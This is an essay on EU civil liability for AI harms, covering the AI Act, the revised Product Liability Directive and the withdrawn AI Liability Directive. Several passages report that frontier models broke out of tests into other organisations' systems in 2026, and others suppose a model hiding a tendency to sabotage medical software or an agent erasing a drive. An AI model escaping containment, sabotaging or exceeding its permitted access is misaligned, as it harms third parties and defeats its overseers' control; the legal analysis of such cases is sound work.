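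Six years later, in *QB v Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), the Court was more generous to the buyer of a diesel car. It held that the EU's vehicle approval and emissions rules also protect the individual buyer of a car with an illegal device that weakens its emissions controls, even though the rules serve public aims such as cleaner air and don't set out a right to damages for buyers. The Court relied partly on the certificate of conformity, which the manufacturer supplies with each car. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which had rejected such claims, then allowed them under section 823(2) and set compensation at 5% to 15% of the purchase price.

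On this reasoning, the ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent is probably the best candidate for a protective statute. The amending regulation's stated purpose is to protect "women, children, other individuals and society", and the victim is the identifiable person in the picture. She can usually already sue whoever made the image, but the ban could also give her a claim against a provider that sold a system without reasonable safeguards. The provider would argue that the recitals only preserve existing national remedies.

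The duties for high-risk systems are good candidates too, once they apply. A rule that a human must oversee a hiring tool protects job applicants, and Article 1 lists health, safety and fundamental rights among the Act's aims.

Frontier developers' own duties are harder to fit into section 823(2). The identifiable groups that Article 53 benefits are copyright holders and companies that build on the model, not people the model injures. Article 55 deals with systemic risk, which the Act defines by its effects on the EU market, public health, public security or society as a whole. A claimant could reply that a threat to public health is a threat to the individuals who fall ill. But no document like the car's certificate connects the developer to each of them, and a court might fear claims from millions of people. A German claim for purely financial loss under Article 55 therefore seems more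 likely to fail than succeed.

People with physical injuries depend less on the answer, because section 823(1) already lets them sue a careless developer. The Act can still help them to prove carelessness. As Frattone points out in Verfassungsblog, its duties give judges a benchmark for the care that a company should have taken. A family could argue that a developer was careless because it skipped an evaluation that EU law required, just as American claimants can point to the breach of a safety statute. (The EU's new product liability rules go further and, in some cases, presume a defect after a breach of mandatory safety rules.)

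### The exclusion for research and testing

All of these arguments depend on a breach of the Act, and some of a developer's most dangerous work may fall outside the Act. Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. This exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) also excludes models and systems that exist solely for scientific research.

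The AI Act's scope is unclear even for academics. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers may come under the Act when they publish code or models on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face, as they normally do alongside a paper.

For frontier developers, the dispute is about tests that go wrong, such as the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's models had entered the platform Hugging Face. The Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used its new powers later that month, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

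OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as reported in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In its first requests to leading developers, the Commission asked, among other things, whether they run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

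Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources thought that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment, even though they happened during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act extends that far.

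The lawyers' doubts have a solid basis in the Act, which lists testing among the excluded activities. The exception for testing in real-world conditions may not help the Commission much either. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. A model that reaches real computers because of a misunderstanding, as Anthropic's did, isn't obviously undergoing such a trial.

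The Commission has some good replies. The exclusion covers only work before release, so it wouldn't protect tests of a model that was already on the market. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold for systemic risk. That duty can arise during training, which suggests that the legislators didn't want to exclude everything before release. The Commission could also focus on what the company did after a test. If it released a model that had escaped from the test, its risk assessment for that model should have covered the escape.

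If the Commission wins, the organisations that the models broke into would mainly gain evidence. A French victim could cite the breach of the Act as a fault, while a German one would face the difficulties with Article 55. If the companies win on the exclusion, victims would have no breach to cite, but they could still sue for carelessness under national law, because the exclusion limits only the Act. The Commission has asked whether the break-ins affected any organisation based in the EU. If they didn't, any damages claims would probably fall under the law of another country, whatever the Commission decides about a fine.

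## Product liability for AI under the new EU directive

A person injured by an AI product in the EU will usually have the best chance of compensation if they sue the manufacturer under the national laws that implement *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive replaces one from 1985 that left it unclear whether software was a product.

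The new rules cover products that companies place on the market, or first put into service in the EU, after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved it a day earlier. Member states may not give injured people more or less protection than the directive does, except where it allows them to.

### Software and its manufacturer

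Article 4 lists software among the products that the directive covers, while American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) add that software counts whether it runs on the buyer's own device or in the cloud. A free chatbot also counts if the company supplies it in the course of business. But information is not a product under the directive, so the rules don't apply to the content of an e-book or to a program's "mere source code". This exclusion could make it harder to sue over a chatbot's answers.

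The manufacturer is whoever develops the product or sells it under their own name, and the recitals expressly include providers of AI systems. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault if the agent injures someone, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. A company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original maker's control and then supplies the modified version. A start-up that retrained an open model to recommend drug doses would probably qualify.

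Many frontier developers are American, and when a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative. The directive's recitals mention representatives under product safety law only as an example, so a court might accept an AI Act representative as a defendant too. However, that representative may have far less money than the developer.

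### A model behind an API

A developer that runs its own chatbot is the manufacturer of the whole product. But many companies build products on another company's model, and their software uses it by sending requests to the developer's servers through an API. The directive never mentions general-purpose models, so lawyers have to fit them into its other categories.

A model that powers another company's app is at least a component, which Article 4 defines as any item, tangible or not, that is part of a product or connected to it. Suppose a fitness company builds a coaching app on a frontier model, and the model recommends a dangerous fast to a diabetic user. The fitness company is liable for the app as a whole. The developer is also liable if a defect in its model made the app defective. The user can then claim full compensation from either company, and the companies can settle later how to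 divide it. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or from the fitness company's instructions, such as a hidden prompt telling the model never to send users to a doctor.

Whether the model is itself a product matters more if the app's maker never agreed to the connection. Suppose a man connects a model to his home automation software, whose maker only makes such connections technically possible. Under the recitals that isn't consent, so the software's maker isn't liable for the model, and the man can sue the model's developer only if the model is a product. The developer could argue that it isn't, because the recitals mention AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from models. This argument looks weak, because Article 4 covers all software and a model running on a company's servers is software. A file of published weights is a harder case because,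 until someone runs it, it somewhat resembles the source code that the recitals exclude.

### How courts will judge a defect

Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts ask what the public at large may expect, not what the individual claimant expected. The claimant doesn't have to propose a reasonable alternative design, though US claimants often must. But the release of a safer model doesn't by itself make the older one defective.

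To decide whether a product is defective, courts consider all the circumstances, including how the company presented it, who its intended users are and how people will foreseeably use it. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, particularly by children, so the maker of a homework chatbot can't assume that pupils will ask it only about homework. A warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe, so small print telling users that AI can make mistakes gives a developer only limited protection.

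Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn after its release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. If a companion chatbot starts to manipulate a user after months of conversation, its maker can't defend itself by showing that the chatbot didn't do so when it was released.

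It will be much harder to decide how many mistakes make an AI system defective. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one medical conversation out of 100,000, and people have 10 million such conversations a month, it gives dangerous advice 100 times a month. The company and the people harmed would disagree about whether this is a good record, and the directive does not set an acceptable rate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise predicts that proving a defect in complex, adaptive systems will raise difficult questions of interpretation.

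An older ruling may help claimants. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), described in Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a group of pacemakers or defibrillators had an abnormally high failure rate, a court could treat any device in the group as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. A claimant might similarly show that one version of a model fails unusually often at a certain task, but she would need failure rates for comparable models.

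### Updates, and models released before the deadline

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence if the cause is software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers therefore keeps control until it switches the model off. If an update makes a previously safe chatbot encourage self-harm, the developer is liable for the resulting harm.

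The developer may also be liable for failing to fix a known weakness. If researchers publish a simple way around a model's safeguards and the developer leaves it open for months, the lack of a fix may make the product defective. However, the directive doesn't oblige companies to issue updates, and a company isn't responsible if the user failed to install one. Models with downloadable weights fall between these cases, because the developer can publish a corrected version but can't replace the copies other people are already running.

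Products on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules. For a model released in November 2026, those rules could apply for as long as anyone uses it, and a minor fix wouldn't change that. A substantial modification would probably bring the model under the new rules, because the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new from the moment of the change, even if the change comes from an AI system's continuous learning. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

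Suppose a developer releases a text-only chatbot in 2025 and updates it in 2027 to let it control the user's computer. The update creates a new hazard, so the new rules probably apply to the updated chatbot. But if the developer wrote in 2025 that it expected to add this ability, it could argue that the old rules still apply. It would be odd if a company could avoid the new rules by making broad forecasts in its risk assessment.

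Developers also put new models into existing chatbots. A claimant would argue that such a model is a new product with its own release date. The company might respond that its product is the chatbot, which has been on the market for years, and that the new model is only an update. The claimant has the better argument, since developers name, test and price each model separately.

### Evidence and presumptions

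A claimant who has presented enough to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. The recitals also allow orders for documents the company would have to compile from information it already holds, such as a list of complaints about overdose advice. They don't obviously allow a court to order new tests on a model the company has retired.

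The directive's disclosure rule is narrower than American discovery, and its strength will vary by country. According to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025), updated in August 2026, Denmark's draft law expressly lets courts order the disclosure of newly compiled documents. Finland's draft limits courts to existing evidence and rules out fines for companies that refuse to disclose it.

If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. An AI agent that erased a whole drive when asked to sort photographs would be a fairly close equivalent, unlike an AI's plausible but mistaken diagnosis.

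If the claimant proves a defect and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. The Court of Justice had already moved in this direction in *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a vaccine case. According to Mondaq, it allowed national courts to rely on serious, specific and consistent presumptions despite the lack of scientific consensus.

Article 10(4), on technically complex cases, is the most important provision for AI. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving her case after the company has disclosed its evidence, but shows that what she alleges is likely, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both. This is a significant concession in countries whose courts normally require a high degree of probability. The recitals name machine learning as a source of complexity, and they don't require the claimant to explain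 how the AI system works or why that makes her case hard to prove.

She still needs some evidence. A saved conversation would help, as would similar complaints from other users or an expert who had put the same question to the model 500 times. The company can rebut any of the presumptions, for example with logs showing that she had switched off a safeguard.

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". That would make the presumption easier to obtain in those countries. But the directive doesn't expressly permit member states to vary this threshold, so the Court of Justice may have to decide whether they can.

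### When a breach of the AI Act helps the claimant

A court must also presume a defect if the product doesn't comply with mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems fit this description well. From August 2028, AI in many medical devices will have to log its operation automatically. If a hospital's scan-reading system lacks the required logging and misses a tumour, the patient can rely on the missing function, because the recitals specifically mention logging. The company would then have to prove that the system was not defective.

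Some of the Act's bans already apply, so they could help sooner. One covers AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. A family whose son died after a chatbot manipulated him could argue that the ban is a safety requirement meant to prevent this sort of harm. Proving the manipulation would probably be the difficult part.

It is unclear whether the duties on developers of general-purpose models count as product safety requirements, and no court can have ruled on this because the rules have yet to take effect. The wording of Article 10 favours the developers, since its test is whether the *product* complies, and many of the duties concern the company instead. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that one commitment in the EU's code of practice,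 a voluntary guide to meeting those duties, requires developers to decide who in the company oversees, owns, monitors and checks its risks. This commitment concerns how the company is organised, so a model cannot itself comply with it or breach it.

The duty to mitigate systemic risks is closer to a product requirement, because the mitigation is often part of the model or the software around it. If a developer released a model with no safeguard against helping to make biological weapons, and an attacker used it to start an epidemic, the victims could plausibly argue that the product itself broke a rule meant to protect public health. The same argument would fail for someone the model misinformed about his medicine, because a single wrong answer is not a systemic risk. Even without the presumption, a court can consider relevant safety requirements when deciding how much safety the public was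 entitled to expect.

### Flaws that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk or state-of-the-art defence, a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Courts look at the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance of a published paper.

The development-risk defence seems to conflict with the recital that holds manufacturers liable for unexpected behaviour. Courts could reconcile the two much as Lior would treat foreseeability in negligence, by looking at the general type of flaw instead of the particular accident. Researchers have known for years that chatbots invent facts, so that defect was discoverable. But if a model had a hidden tendency to sabotage medical software that no existing test could have revealed, and patients were hurt,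 the developer would have a serious defence. This may be the sort of failure that people worry about most in frontier models.

The period relevant to the defence includes the time the company controls the product, so a developer that still hosts the model would have trouble relying on the defence for harm that occurs after someone publishes the flaw. Member states may also drop the defence in some circumstances. Covington found that Finland's draft leaves it out, whereas Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden keep it, sometimes with exceptions. A person harmed by an undiscoverable flaw could therefore be compensated in Finland but not in Germany.

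### Harm outside the directive

The directive protects only natural persons, so a design firm has no claim under it if an AI agent wrecks the firm's servers. An insurer can still sue if it has paid a person's losses and taken over that person's claim.

Property that the owner uses only for work is also excluded. If an AI-controlled heater burns down a self-employed photographer's studio, she can claim for a laptop she also used at home but not for lamps she used only on paid jobs. The rule for data is stricter, because any professional use excludes the data. If an AI agent erases her hard drive, she can recover the cost of restoring her family pictures but not her clients' wedding albums. If she can restore everything from a free backup, she may have no material loss.

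The directive compensates for injury and damage but not for purely financial losses. If an AI agent misread an instruction and sold a customer's shares at a loss of €30,000, the customer would have to rely on contract law or on national rules about fault. ActuIA notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes, and the directive wouldn't help them recover money lost in a bad trade.

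The recitals also exclude claims based only on discrimination or a violation of privacy. A woman rejected by a hiring tool because of her sex would need to claim under equality law, and someone whose medical history was revealed by a chatbot would need to claim under the GDPR. Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised, so a user could claim for clinical depression caused by a chatbot but not for humiliation alone.

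The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a small medical model as a hobby isn't liable for it, but a company that builds the model into a paid app is. A large developer that gives away a model's weights to attract customers has a weaker claim to this exemption, since the directive also covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small software firms, Januschewsky (2026) tentatively takes a similar view of free tools on a company's website.

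The directive also leaves a gap for harm caused during testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate over who should be responsible for AI agents that do damage before their commercial release. A manufacturer can avoid liability under the directive by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. If an unreleased model escaped from an American laboratory and erased a Belgian family's photographs, the developer could probably avoid liability this way.

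A victim has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to sue normally expires ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification to the product starts a new expiry period.

### A chatbot's medical advice

Suppose a self-employed decorator in Hamburg takes a blood thinner. In March 2027 he asks a chatbot, which an American company released two months earlier, whether he can take ibuprofen for his back. The chatbot wrongly tells him that this is safe. The combination can cause severe bleeding, and after ten days he is in hospital. He loses €6,000 in earnings.

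The new rules apply because of the release date. The company's best argument is probably that the decorator is complaining about information, which is not a product. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a painful skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the mistake didn't make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was separate from the newspaper as a physical object.

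The decorator would answer that the chatbot's software produced the advice when he asked, rather than passing on advice that someone else had written. According to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". He has the stronger case, because the recitals' examples of information, such as e-books and media files, are fixed content. But a judge could reasonably treat the chatbot's answer like the newspaper's column. If the Court of Justice took that view, the directive would protect chatbot users much less, while people injured by an AI-controlled car or insulin pump would keep their claims.

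If the decorator wins this point, he has to prove a defect. The company will cite its disclaimer and say that nobody expects a pharmacist's accuracy from a general chatbot. He can reply that companies know people ask chatbots about medicines, and that any standard reference work lists this interaction. He has the conversation as evidence, and he can ask the court for the company's test results on drug interactions and any earlier complaints. He should succeed if the records show that the model made the same mistake in one test out of five, but the outcome is hard to predict if it happened once in 50,000 attempts.

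Causation should be easier to prove. The conversation shows why he took the tablets, and bleeding is the typical result of that mistake, so the court can presume the causal link. The state-of-the-art defence would probably fail, since both the drug interaction and chatbots' tendency to make things up were well known.

The court could still reduce the award if he was careless, for instance because the leaflet in the packet warned against the combination. If it put his share of the blame at one third, he would get €4,000 for his lost earnings. He could also claim for pain and suffering, which German law allows, and his health insurer could try to recover the hospital bill. The café owner who opened a week late because the decorator was in hospital would get nothing under the directive, as her loss is purely financial.

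### The end of the cap on total liability

The 1985 directive let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than €70 million. Germany set its cap at €85 million. Such a cap would have mattered for AI because millions of people can use the same defective model. If one defect injured 1,000 people and each lost €200,000, their losses would total €200 million, and under the German cap they would have recovered 42.5% of that.

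The new directive forbids caps on liability, both in national law and in a company's terms of service. It also removes the old €500 threshold for property damage. But the German cap can still apply to claims under the old rules, which cover models released before 9 December 2026. Victims may also go uncompensated if the developer can't pay, because the directive lets member states use compensation schemes but doesn't require them to have any.

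### Which member states are ready

Many member states will miss the December deadline for their national laws. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted only three that had finished, and the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) listed the same three in September. Germany has since published its new law, on 27 October. Austria published a draft in October, but Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament. The table combines these updates with Reed Smith's count, so it may be out of date for other states.

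| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, but no published draft | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The delay matters because a person can't normally rely on an unimplemented directive against a private company. Suppose Spain still has no new law in March 2027, and the decorator lives in Seville instead of Hamburg. He would have to sue the developer under the existing Spanish statute. The judge would have to interpret the statute in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows, but couldn't rewrite it. If the decorator lost because of that limit, he might be able to claim compensation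 from the Spanish state, because the Court of Justice has held since 1991 that governments can be liable for losses they cause by failing to implement a directive.

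## The dispute over a separate EU law on AI liability

The revised Product Liability Directive does not cover companies when an AI agent wrecks their servers, or job applicants when a biased hiring tool rejects them. These claimants often have to prove fault under national law. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to make such claims easier to litigate. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, before the full European Parliament had voted on it.

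### What the directive would have changed

The directive dealt only with evidence and proof, and would have left each member state to define fault and decide which losses deserve compensation. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which updated the 2022 text to match the AI Act, it would have covered any type of damage to any type of victim, including companies.

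Under Article 3, a court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system that the claimant suspected of causing damage. As under the revised Product Liability Directive, the claimant had to make her claim plausible and the court had to limit its order. If she hadn't sued yet, she also had to show that the company had refused her request for the evidence. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

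Article 4 dealt with causation. When a company's carelessness leads an AI system to do harm, there are two links to prove: the carelessness affected the system's output, and the output caused the damage. The first is usually harder, because it is difficult to show how a flaw in the training data produced one particular answer. A court would presume that first link if:

- the claimant proved that the defendant had broken a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of damage (or the court presumed this because the defendant had withheld evidence);
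- it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output; and
- the claimant proved that the output had caused her damage.

In the Commission's examples of the second condition, letting a system operate outside its permitted area could well influence what it does, but failing to file a document with an authority could not. Claims against the provider of a high-risk system had to rest on particular breaches of the AI Act, such as poor training data or inadequate human oversight. For systems that weren't high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link herself. The defendant could always rebut the presumption.

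Suppose a hiring tool rejects a woman in Lille, and she suspects that its maker trained it mostly on the records of successful men. EU equality law eases her burden of proof against the employer, but in *Meister* (2012) the Court of Justice held that this law doesn't entitle a rejected applicant to find out whether the employer hired someone else. Under the directive, she could collect other applicants' results to make her suspicion plausible, then ask a court to order the maker to hand over its records on the training data. If the data fell short of the AI Act's standards, the court could presume that this caused her rejection. She would still have to prove that the rejection cost her money, and the maker could argue that the tool rejected her for lacking a required licence.

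She would lose this help if the tool only gave her a low score and a recruiter then turned her down. Recital 15 excluded damage that a person causes after taking an AI system's advice, on the theory that AI makes causation no harder to prove in such cases. Frattone objects in Verfassungsblog that people often follow the system's recommendation without checking it. Frattone thinks courts could have narrowed the exclusion by following *Schufa* (2023), in which the Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision in itself if the lender relies on it heavily.

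The exclusion would have mattered even more for chatbots. The decorator in Hamburg swallowed the ibuprofen himself on a chatbot's advice, so the directive probably wouldn't have helped him. The disclosure rule wouldn't have covered most general-purpose chatbots and agents either, because they aren't high-risk systems under the AI Act. Among people harmed by frontier models, the directive would have most helped those harmed by an agent acting on its own, but even they would have had only the weaker version of the presumption.

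### Three years without a vote

The Parliament had asked for stronger rules in a 2020 resolution by Axel Voss, a German conservative, which called for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI. The Commission chose to start with rules on proof and to reconsider strict liability, possibly with compulsory insurance, five years after those rules took effect. Most of the businesses it had consulted thought strict liability was disproportionate.

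Parliament then suspended its work on the proposal until it had adopted the AI Act, according to its chronology of the file, *AI liability directive*. The Commission sent its updated text in July 2024. That September, Parliament published a study that its Legal Affairs Committee had requested. In it, Hacker (2024) criticises the Commission for its incomplete review of the policy options and its abridged cost-benefit analysis, especially for strict liability. He proposes extending the directive to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, which would have closed much of the gap for chatbots and agents. He also discusses a mixture of fault-based and strict liability, and recommends replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability.

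Voss, who was leading the Parliament's work on the proposal, published a timetable on 21 January 2025. He planned a draft report in June, a committee vote in January 2026 and a full Parliament vote the following month. Member states would then have had about two years to implement the directive. It would have covered only damage that occurred after that, so even on schedule it would not have applied to any damage before 2028.

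Voss opened a six-week consultation on 3 February. Eight days later, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme, and it formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October. Frattone had predicted that the Court of Justice would probably uphold the withdrawal if anyone challenged it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* records that the committee voted against suing on 3 December.

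### Why the Commission withdrew it

The work programme gave the reason as "no foreseeable agreement", and there is good evidence that agreement was a long way off. Sasdelli reports in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* that diplomats had been indifferent to the proposal from the start. Freeman, a lawyer at Covington, describes strong opposition from a coalition of national governments in the Council. In the Parliament, the Internal Market Committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and urged the Legal Affairs Committee to reject it. The Commission was also trying to simplify EU law, particularly for the digital sector.

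The evidence for American pressure is much weaker. US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris on the day the Commission published its programme. Such a document takes weeks to prepare, so the speech itself can hardly have prompted it, but the new administration's hostility to EU tech rules was already well known. Frattone thinks American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects were poor anyway. The proposal's supporters in the Parliament mostly blamed the tech industry's demands for simpler rules.

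These explanations are inferred from timing and political context, but the timing does need explaining. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings until June 2025, had said it wanted to continue work on the proposal. The Commission therefore gave up while the governments were still willing to talk, which looks more like a choice of priorities than the collapse of a negotiation. The simplification drive could easily explain that choice without any American involvement.

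### The case for common rules

Supporters of an EU law first point to the differences between national courts. The Commission warned that without common rules, companies and victims would face "27 different liability regimes". A company that sells an AI agent across the EU could face any of them, depending on where the damage occurs.

The standard of proof varies between EU member states. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a test, its AI agent wrecks a firm's servers, and the evidence makes it 60% likely that skipping the test caused the damage. An Irish or Italian court would generally find for the firm, because it asks whether causation is more likely than not. A German judge generally has to be convinced firmly enough to set reasonable doubts aside, so the firm would probably lose. The directive wouldn't have changed either standard, but if the German judge had accepted that the causal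 link was excessively difficult to prove, causation would have been presumed and the developer would have had to disprove it.

National rules on fault differ as well. Under Article 2050 of Italy's Civil Code, anyone who carries on a dangerous activity must prove that they took every suitable precaution, and a claimant could argue that running an autonomous agent is such an activity. French law can hold whoever controls a thing liable for the damage it causes, even without fault, although it is doubtful whether software counts as a thing. German claimants usually have to prove carelessness, but the courts have long required makers of defective products to disprove it.

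Access to evidence also varies. Irish courts can order extensive disclosure before trial, while German judges are much more restrictive. Frattone cites a 2014 decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a credit-scoring formula as a trade secret.

The cost of these differences to businesses is harder to estimate. In a 2020 survey cited by the Commission, 43% of the companies planning to adopt AI named liability as an external obstacle, more than any other obstacle. The Commission estimated that common rules on proof would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. That estimate is open to doubt because it rests on a 2021 study, which predates ChatGPT, and because Hacker has criticized the cost-benefit analysis. Frattone doubts that companies would have gained much, because the directive did not change the substance of liability and they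 would still have needed lawyers in every country. She therefore thinks that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses.

National governments may also widen the differences. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Parliament, points to Germany's law on automated driving and an Italian bill on AI. Italy has since passed its bill, which authorises the government to write special rules on the burden of proof for damage caused by AI. If other countries do the same, a developer could face new AI rules in each of them on top of the existing differences.

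### The case against another directive

Opponents answer that victims can already use product liability and national fault law, and that a third set of rules would mostly create more legal disputes. In Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, Mindy Duffourc argues for national law because fault depends heavily on context and legal tradition, and judges have adapted it to new technologies before. She thinks common rules may emerge more successfully from their decisions than from EU legislation. She also thinks the directive did not address the main difficulty, which is establishing fault. When an opaque medical system harms a patient, it may be unclear whether anybody was at fault, and a presumption about causation doesn't help a claimant who can't prove that someone was.

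The presumption would also be complicated to use. A claimant might first have to argue about whether the system was high-risk, whether it had acted or only advised, and whether the causal link was "excessively difficult" to prove. A well-funded defendant could contest each point, and courts in different countries could interpret the same vague words differently.

Bertolini's criticism is especially useful to the opponents because he wants an EU liability law and still thinks this one was bad. He compares four options: withdrawing the directive, keeping it unchanged, adding a clear fault-based rule for high-risk systems, and replacing it with strict liability for those systems. He ranks the unchanged directive last, below withdrawal. He expects that national courts would soon have gone back to familiar rules that served victims better, leaving the EU with the same patchwork of national rules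 plus a law that stood in the way of a better one.

Bertolini prefers strict liability for a single operator, the one that controls the high-risk system and profits from it. Under that rule, the woman in Lille would need neither the training records nor a presumption about them. But he also considers the revised Product Liability Directive inadequate, because victims still have to prove a defect. His study mainly shows that the 2022 text was a poor remedy, and it doesn't support the opponents' broader claim that existing law is enough. That claim is weakest for victims whom product liability leaves out, such as companies, because their chances of compensation depend so much on the country where the damage happens.

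### New demands after the 2026 break-ins

The dispute resumed after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems in July 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that several members of the Parliament see a gap in the law where companies' experiments harm people or European businesses. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

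The Parliament debated the question on 22 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialists want the old directive back, while Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Van Sparrentak accused the Commission of scrapping rules to please Donald Trump. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that parts of it have yet to take effect. That is a fair reason to wait before adding safety duties, but it doesn't address the complaint about compensation.

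Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal on the Commission's behalf and blamed it on "a big reluctance by the Council" (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He said that the Commission had supported the directive, and that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. The calls for a new law have not yet led to a formal proposal. Some support has come from an unexpected source, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

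Reviving the 2022 text unchanged would do little for a European company that suffered a similar break-in. The text wasn't limited to products on the market, so it could have applied to a test, and it covered companies as victims. But a general-purpose model under test isn't normally a high-risk system, so the company couldn't use the directive to get the developer's test plans or internal messages. The presumption wouldn't help much either. Once a developer has admitted that its model broke in, the company mainly has to prove that the developer set up the test carelessly, and the developer holds the records that would show this. Van Sparrentak's act would therefore need a disclosure rule that covers general-purpose models before their release, or liability without proof of fault.

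## The view that developers should pay for catastrophes without proof of fault

Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, already applies to a few dangerous activities. A blasting company has to pay if debris from a careful dynamite blast hits a passer-by, and the owner of a well-guarded pet tiger has to pay if it bites off a neighbour's hand. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* uses both examples to argue for strict liability in frontier AI development. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model bill that would impose it, but only for catastrophes.

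### Why Weil prefers strict liability

A developer earns money from its model, while strangers bear much of the risk. Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that unhappy users can switch to a competitor, but someone who catches a disease that a terrorist made with a model's help has no such leverage. A developer that had to pay for these harms would have reason to keep adding precautions until the next one cost more than the harm it prevented.

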